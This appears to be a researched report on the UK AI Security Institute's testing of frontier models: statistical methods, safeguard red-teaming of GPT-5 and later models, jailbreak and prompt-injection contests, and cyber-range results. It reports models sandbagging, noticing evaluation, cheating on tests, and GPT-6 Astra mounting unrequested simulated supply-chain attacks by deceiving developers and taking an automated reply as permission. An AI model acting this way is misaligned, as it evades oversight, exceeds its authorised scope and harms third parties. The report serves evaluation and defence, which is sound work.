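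For most automated tests, the institute runs each task ten times. If a model succeeds in three of the ten attempts, its success rate on that task is 0.3. Its overall score is the average across tasks, and the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that average, is

SE = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.06, or six percentage points. More attempts at the same tasks usually reduce it less than adding new tasks would, because much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. The formula also treats the tasks as independent. If several of them depend on the same skill, the true uncertainty is greater than the error bars show.

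### Inspect

The institute runs its evaluations on Inspect, software that it wrote and released to the public in April 2024. Testers use it to write prompts, choose which tools a model may use, hold conversations of several turns, and have a second model grade the answers. Without a common framework, each team would have to write its own code, and small differences in that code could change the scores.

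Anyone can use or alter Inspect. The institute has also released dozens of ready-made tests for it and a toolkit for running agents in sandboxes. These are closed environments meant to keep agents away from real systems. Inspect Scout helps testers search the transcripts of a model's actions. Agents' transcripts can be very long, so the institute later added Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to read closely.

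Another tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending repeated runs of a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. It continues running tasks whose estimates are still uncertain. Running every task ten times would waste effort on those the model always passes or always fails.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published more of its software in an *Engineering Playbook*, which arranges the parts of a testing platform in five layers. The institute suggested that other organisations could use the playbook to build their own institutes. Outsiders can use the software to examine how the institute runs and scores its tests.

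### Agreeing on methods with other governments

Two institutes that use the same software may still test a model differently, for example if one gives it ten minutes to attempt a task and the other gives it a day. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science exists partly to settle such differences. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

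By then, members had tested agents together in a 2025 exercise on fraud, cyber security and leaks of sensitive information. When they met in San Diego that December, they found growing agreement on the basic principles of evaluation. They also agreed that evaluators should test AI systems, which include the tools, instructions and filters around a model, as well as models themselves. Their view was close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that a safe model may not make a safe product. But the AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that they had not settled how to test systems.

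The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers automated evaluations of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that no person judges the individual answers in these evaluations. The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses.

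The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives guidance in four parts. First, evaluators should define what they want to learn and choose suitable benchmarks. Second, they should make results comparable by attending to the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. Third, they should repeat and improve elicitation until they have a good measure of the ability being tested. The fourth part covers running the tests, keeping logs and finding errors.

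This agreement covers the easiest part of the work, automated evaluation. It does not cover expert red-teaming or human uplift studies, and members have not yet agreed on best practice for agents, their next priority. None of the four parts addresses how high a score should be before a government acts.

At the time of the Seoul meeting, individual members published papers on other open questions. Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems in realistic environments and judging how they reach a result as well as the result. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to begin by asking which decision a test would inform and what result would change it. They should then run light tests and go further only if they find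 something, much as the UK institute had planned its tiers of testing.

The members' interests differ too. The guidance builds on a NIST publication, and in February NIST (2026) wrote that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the US centre's efforts. It added that the centre would use the Network to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement. Britain also makes agreements with individual countries. In October 2026 it renewed one with Canada. The two countries will work on compatible security standards, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

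### Trends outside cyber security

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so its figures probably understate what the best current models can do. Outside cyber security, the institute measured these changes:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% success (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
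| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Advice on laboratory problems, compared with experts | no model ahead before mid-2024 | almost 90% above (2025) |
| Skills needed for self-replication | under 5% success (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |

The comparisons with experts are relative, so a model 60% above the experts' average of 38% on the biology questions scored about 61%. On laboratory problems, experts averaged 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. In late 2024, the institute found the first models that could write feasible protocols. By mid-2025, models gave better advice than experts when working from photographs, such as a picture of bacteria in a dish. This matters because a novice may not know how to describe what has gone wrong.

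Models were less reliable when they had to complete a whole sequence of steps. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to put them together in the right order. Models showed the same weakness in the self-replication tests. They did best at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto another machine and stay there. The 60% score comes from 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, all simpler than the real actions. A high average on separate skills is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out the whole plan undetected.

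The institute also looked at how people already use AI. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used it for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. During one outage of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, users posted in its Reddit forum at more than 30 times the normal rate. Many described symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness. But people who join a forum about AI companions are likely to be more attached to them than most users, so their posts don't show how common such dependence is.

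### What the institute publishes, and why it does not certify models

The AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It did publish some evaluations of named models, including two in late 2024 with its American counterpart. The trends report combines results from many models without naming them or their developers. The institute says it wants to show how the field is moving without ranking companies. It also withholds details of its high-risk tasks, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may contain information useful to someone trying to make one.

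That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not the names of the models. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't learn from the trends report which one has weaker safeguards. Naming companies might make them less willing to give the institute access, but this is an inference, not the institute's stated reason. The institute has been more open about cyber security in 2026, publishing several results for named models.

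The institute has never offered its results as safety certificates, and the limitations it lists explain why. Its testers often can't train a model further, don't give it as much computing power as they could, and don't always build special software to help it. Doing any of these could reveal more ability. In late 2024, the best such software raised the average success rate on a public set of programming problems by almost 40% over a basic setup. A model that fails a test might therefore pass it a month later with better software.

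A model may also mislead its testers by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. The institute confirmed that some models can do this when instructed to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs that models had done so without being told. It found no model that wrote down an intention to underperform. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and acted differently. The search is reassuring about models that reveal their plans in their written reasoning, but the monitor could have missed a model that did not.

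A model's success in a test can also overstate the danger it poses outside the test. To certify a model, the institute would need an agreed level of acceptable risk and some confidence that the test had found the model's real limits, and it has neither.

The government has sometimes described the results more confidently than the institute does. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), on the government's website, claims to give an authoritative picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". The tests are much better evidence of what systems can do than of what they cannot, because a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

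### Advice to developers and outside opinion

On 12 October 2026 the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices the institute thinks frontier developers most urgently need and how it will develop them with industry and others. This extends its work from testing finished models to advising on how companies build and control them. It had already moved in this direction by looking for weaknesses in the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

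Testers who have examined models from several companies are well placed to give such advice, because each company sees mainly its own mistakes. But if a developer follows the institute's advice and the model still proves dangerous, the institute will have to report a failure that is partly its own. The institute's credibility as an adviser also depends on its own security, which it had to tighten after its test agents acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

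Outside opinion has been mostly favourable. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the institute one of Britain's "most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem", though techUK represents technology companies and had lobbied for the extra money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, called the institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and said it provided the help that AI executives were asking governments for. The New York Times reported that it was becoming a blueprint for other governments. When Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. This access is good evidence of the institute's technical skill, but it doesn't show how much harm the testing has prevented.

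The criticism is mainly about what happens after a test. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told developers in October 2026 not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, but he had no power to stop them. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government's wider package of AI measures contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes both). She objected that even mandatory reporting of serious incidents was still only under consideration, and that it might apply to essential-service operators harmed by an AI agent rather than to the company that built the agent.

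## Red-teaming of safeguards before release

The UK institute cannot order a developer to change a model, but developers have changed their safeguards after its red-teamers broke them. The best-documented case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. For about three months before the release, the institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons.

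A successful attack on a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, so an attacker can keep using it throughout a long project. OpenAI expected that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm with its models would need weeks or months of persistent questioning, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

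### The layers around GPT-5

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model. The company trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and to give only general answers where detailed ones could be dangerous. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and passed them to a second AI model, which determined whether the user could see an answer. OpenAI also scanned conversations for misuse and could ban users or, in extreme cases, notify the police.

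No single layer was reliable against skilled attackers. On difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates in relevant subjects, the model's training alone produced a safe answer about 92% of the time. On another hard set, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, the monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content. A determined attacker will look for attacks that defeat both layers at once, so a larger share would get through than the roughly 1.3% (0.08 × 0.16) expected if the layers failed independently at those rates.

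### Find, report, fix and retest

The institute began this work in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, in July and of GPT-5 on 7 August. The two teams met about once a week and repeated the same four steps:

1. Find. Institute specialists in biosecurity and in attacks on AI searched for universal jailbreaks, both by hand and with automated methods. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some defences so that they could examine others separately.
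2. Report. The institute wrote up each weakness in detail, and OpenAI's staff assessed the reports. There were more than a dozen.
3. Fix. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further.
4. Retest. The institute attacked the strengthened version, sometimes in a special configuration that OpenAI had built in response to earlier results. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks the institute had found to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

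Developers can fix individual flaws quickly. In July the US centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computers the agent was using. The centre's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, but the product was already on sale, so users had been exposed until then.

### What the testers found

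OpenAI also hired private testers to attack the biological safeguards. Its system card makes it possible to compare their results with the institute's:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 biologists under contract | about 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks reported; 3 gave specific, usable information, which the monitor would have blocked |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 80 hours in one week | partial bypasses, and a possible complete one that made the answers much worse |
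| Participants on Gray Swan's testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports; the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI checked, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| UK institute | May to August, hours not published | several bypasses of the trained refusals, and one of every layer |

The institute's jailbreaks that bypassed the model's trained refusals did not weaken its abilities, but the monitor flagged the resulting answers. A more serious jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI wrote on release day that this jailbreak "is being patched" and that anyone developing the same attack in practice would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account.

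Marta Granados Hernández gives a more reassuring account in a 2026 commentary for CEPA, a policy institute focused on transatlantic relations. She writes that the UK institute found over a dozen weaknesses, each of which could have let someone make a biological weapon, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI gives a matching number, but its count also covers ChatGPT Agent. Her other claims go beyond the primary documents. OpenAI wrote that some reports led to one kind of fix and some to another, but it did not claim to have finished them all before release. Its system card shows that at least one fix was incomplete. The documents also do not show that the weaknesses would have enabled anyone to develop a weapon. OpenAI was unsure whether the model could give a novice that much help, and its monitor caught most of what the institute got past the model's refusals.

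The institute has published very little about the case. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post from September 2025, contains no findings and directs readers to the companies' own accounts. NIST also directed readers to those accounts when it credited the US centre's work with concrete security improvements. OpenAI reported the institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during its development. The institute has not publicly disputed this, but the only public source for its view is OpenAI, the company it tested.

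### A later model, with the last step missing

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red-teaming for advanced cyber security and biology, and includes evaluations of the model's cyber abilities by the UK institute and the US centre. The UK institute also tested the cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

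After testers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The public therefore does not know whether the update worked. By contrast, the institute had been able to attack successive repaired versions of GPT-5's safeguards.

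OpenAI has been more specific about what it changed in later models. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's internal activity, and used more than 700,000 hours of processor time (about 80 years on one chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it put more work into training the model itself to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

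The changes to GPT-5 mostly fixed problems in the product and its monitoring, while the changes to Astra altered more of the model itself. OpenAI doesn't attribute the later changes to the institute's GPT-5.5 result, so it is unclear how much that test contributed. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier test periods against new models. This keeps old weaknesses from returning unnoticed, but a high score against known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

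### Expert time as a measure of strength

The AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its Trends Report compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert broke the earlier system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later system's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

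This comparison covers two unnamed systems, so it can't show a steady rate of improvement. The AI Security Institute claims only that the time is increasing for certain models and kinds of request. GPT-5.5's six hours isn't a comparable third data point because it concerns cyber security instead of biology. Seven hours is also no more than a working day, although the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

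Safeguards have improved unevenly. Those against biological misuse are among the strongest, and the same model may be much quicker to jailbreak on other subjects. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. Open-weight models are the hardest to protect, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

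The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into them. In its data, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). Companies therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models do. Even good safeguards mostly give governments and companies time to prepare, since other developers will eventually build equally capable models at lower cost and may not protect them.

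### A public contest against AI agents

The data on ability and resistance came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK institute sponsored it together with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Gray Swan and the institute wrote together, reports the results.

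Nearly 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as an assistant with access to medical records. The violations they sought included leaking private information, producing prohibited content and taking forbidden actions. The models had imitation tools, so no attack could harm a real person. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which model they were attacking. The UK and US institutes coordinated the judging. An automated judge marked the entries first, and institute experts were available to decide appeals.

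Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour tested. The average success rate per user session was 12.7%. It was 5.7% when participants gave an agent instructions directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material it would read, such as a web page. The 27.1% figure is more worrying, since agents are useful largely because they can read such material unsupervised.

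The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so different companies' products may share weaknesses and fail under the same attack.

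*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't show that agents had become safer since 2025, because participants now also had to hide the attack from the user and could use only hidden instructions. Participants could also see the agent's earlier conversation before attacking, which gave them an unrealistic advantage.

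### What a failed search is worth

As in tests of ability, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a working jailbreak shows that the tested version has a weakness, while testers who find none may not have looked hard enough.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts shows how the evidence grows with effort. If independent attempts each have probability *p* of success, the chance that all *n* fail is

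(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the success rate per attempt, *p*, were 0.3%, a thousand attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. Testers who fail a thousand times can therefore be fairly confident that *p* is below 0.3%. In general, after *n* failures they can be fairly confident that it is below about 3/*n*. They have to double their attempts to halve that limit, and they can never bring it to zero. Even a small *p* may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. At the 0.5% success rate of the most resistant model in the 2026 contest, 500 independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success.

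Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works. Trying many variations of one ineffective attack also reveals little about whether a different attack would work. Dziemian and colleagues found that in the 2026 contest, successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. There was no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

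Tests of GPT-5 show that failing to find a jailbreak doesn't mean none exists. FAR.AI searched for a week without finding a complete jailbreak that preserved the quality of the answers. The UK institute, with more time and inside information, found one that evaded every layer. After release, at least three groups of outside researchers said they had jailbroken the model, according to SC Media, though not necessarily its biological safeguards. OpenAI had acknowledged that unknown universal jailbreaks might remain. To let the search continue after GPT-5.5's release, it invited selected researchers to submit such jailbreaks through a bounty programme, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT 5.5*.

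The institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A criminal without these advantages may find it much harder to reproduce a jailbreak the testers found. If testers with these advantages find no jailbreak, that is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search by people who have only the public product. A report of a failed search should therefore give the testers' hours, skills and access. OpenAI published hours for its private testers but not for the institute.

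### Free quality testing for developers

One objection to this arrangement is that taxpayers are paying for work the developers should fund themselves. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from government specialists, fixed its products and then sold them. It also listed wider adoption of AI among the benefits of the collaboration. A company may gain publicity too. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*, Schwartz wrote that a government "stamp of approval" from the US institute would help OpenAI win trust, and warned that OpenAI's lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the institute's purpose.

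UK AISI says it aims to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. The public benefits if the resulting fixes make a widely used model harder to misuse. Officials also learn how strong the safeguards are, which they could not learn from a private firm that reported only to its client. Because the institute works with several developers, it can see weaknesses that their products share. The organisers of the 2026 contest gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, but gave the full set to the UK and US institutes.

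The institute has not replaced OpenAI's own testing. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5 across all subjects, and the automated search for GPT-5.6 was far larger. Public money is easiest to justify where government testers find faults that others miss, as they did with GPT-5, or where they need secret knowledge. It is harder to justify for routine faults that a contractor could find. An industry levy, like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested for regulation, could pay for that work.

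The reply is less convincing about what the public gets. Officials may have learned a great deal from the GPT-5 tests, but the institute published none of its findings and left OpenAI to describe them. Its own staff had also taken part in the project whose final safeguards it judged favourably. The public would get more for its money if the institute published a short account of what it found, what the developer fixed and what remained unfixed at release, which it could do without revealing the attacks.

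## The 2026 cyber evaluations

The UK institute has published far more about models' hacking abilities than it did about GPT-5's safeguards. In April 2026 it released results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced and was offering only to a limited group of partners for defensive work. It has since released results for several OpenAI models, usually with enough detail for outsiders to judge how much they can conclude from the numbers.

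### Two practice networks

AISI began testing models' cyber abilities in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at such challenges 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each challenge tests a single skill, while a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. In a statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, the institute credits the American security company with helping to design and build them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and the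 institute estimates that people would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview had ten attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck among the ordinary office computers on the way to the industrial equipment, so its failure to complete the range revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

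In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI noted that a later version of a model can change the institute's estimates as much as a new model can. A developer could therefore pass a test with one version and release a noticeably more capable one under the same name.

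Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. They had no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

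### What ten attempts can support

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so an increase from three successes to six may not mean that ability doubled. The 95% intervals in this table were calculated for this report from the institute's published counts, using the exact binomial method.

| Model and range | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
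| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview (May), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview (May), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 (May), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely, but that alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the results directly. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. Testers would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

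The six successes don't by themselves establish that the newer version is better, though its success on Cooling Tower is some evidence that it is. GPT-5.5's reported score also rose without a new release. The institute first reported two completed attempts out of ten, according to Digital Watch, and three a few weeks later.

Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at The Last Ones, but it may still be able to finish, because a model with a 25% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts failed attempts. Mythos Preview's lead of six steps is better evidence of an advance than its three successes to Opus 4.6's none, although some steps are much harder than others.

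These intervals reflect only random variation between attempts at the same network. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but testers would still have to guess how the model would do on a differently built one.

### How fast cyber abilities grow

The institute measures the rate of progress with its shorter tasks, because two ranges are too few. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if it could use 2.5 million tokens on each.

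The institute fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 the institute estimated *d* at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. An 8-month doubling time means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and a 4.7-month doubling time means about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May the institute did not know whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

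Two checks support the February estimate. When the institute left out any single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months. Results on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

The method barely works for the newest models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. When a model passes the longest tasks every time, testers can tell that its horizon is long but cannot measure it.

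Without its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute could not calculate a horizon, because the best models would succeed too often. The limit also makes models from different years easier to compare, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes both models' measured abilities and how fast they appear to improve. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the limit testers choose, and the 4.7-month figure may not hold for an attacker who uses more tokens.

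The institute has also compared open-weight models with the best private ones on cyber tasks. In July 2026 it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as private models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern continues, a developer that restricts a dangerous model gives defenders a few months before anyone can download something similar.

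### A harder network

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved it.

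Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the simulated network's security. The network has separate sections for the office, administrators and researchers, and its machines have automated protection. The builders planted an attack route in the earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy. The model starts without a login and has to recover a scrambled copy of the research section's main administrator password.

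Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Sampling error is a much smaller problem with results this consistent. The 95% intervals, calculated as before, are 74–100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72–100% for GPT-6 Astra.

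Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison suggested above for Mythos Preview, with 40 attempts for each of two versions, would cost about $13,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. Larger samples therefore look affordable, at least when testers have enough time with the model.

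The institute also reported that a misconfigured router in its test set-up let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. The models could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would do from outside. The institute plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

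Zero Energy still lacked human or AI defenders who could respond to an attack. Its builders had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. However, it may have been more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is good evidence that the models can get through a carefully secured network on their own when nobody is monitoring it.

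### Attacks that nobody requested

In the ranges, testers tell a model to attack, then measure how far it gets. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that were out of bounds. Models from several developers had already attacked real out-of-bounds targets during cyber tests, including some of the institute's own tests.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers asked the model only to complete a cyber evaluation. They used Petri, a tool in which other language models invent the responses of every computer and person the tested model deals with. Nothing the model did could reach a real system. The testers also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, to see what the model would attempt without them.

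The institute was looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. After the institute rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

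Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A rule that agents must ask before acting would therefore not have prevented these attacks.

OpenAI described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's and the institute's findings could both be correct, because OpenAI averaged over ordinary work, while the institute recreated situations in which models had already gone wrong. A model can behave better on average and still become worse in rare, dangerous situations. The institute's 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra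 would attack someone in normal use, and OpenAI's average gives little reassurance to anyone who runs cyber tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticised OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the company had included them in the system card.

### Weak elicitation

Most of these test results probably understate what the models could do. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps of The Last Ones as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to improve further with more tokens. GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of the longest of the short tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit, but succeeded on every attempt when testers removed the limit. The institute also gave models only simple scaffolding when it estimated their time horizons.

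A fixed budget limit holds newer models back more, since they make better use of a large budget, so it can hide part of the gap between an old model and a new one. After Zero Energy, the institute wrote that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It had not measured how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common danger.

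The institute partly addresses this by showing how performance changes as a model uses more tokens, instead of giving a single score. For The Last Ones, it plotted the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used. If the line is still rising at the token limit, the score understates what the model can do. If the line is flat, more tokens probably won't help, but different software still might.

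### Cheating

A model can also score too high by cheating, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five attempted to cheat without being prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer.

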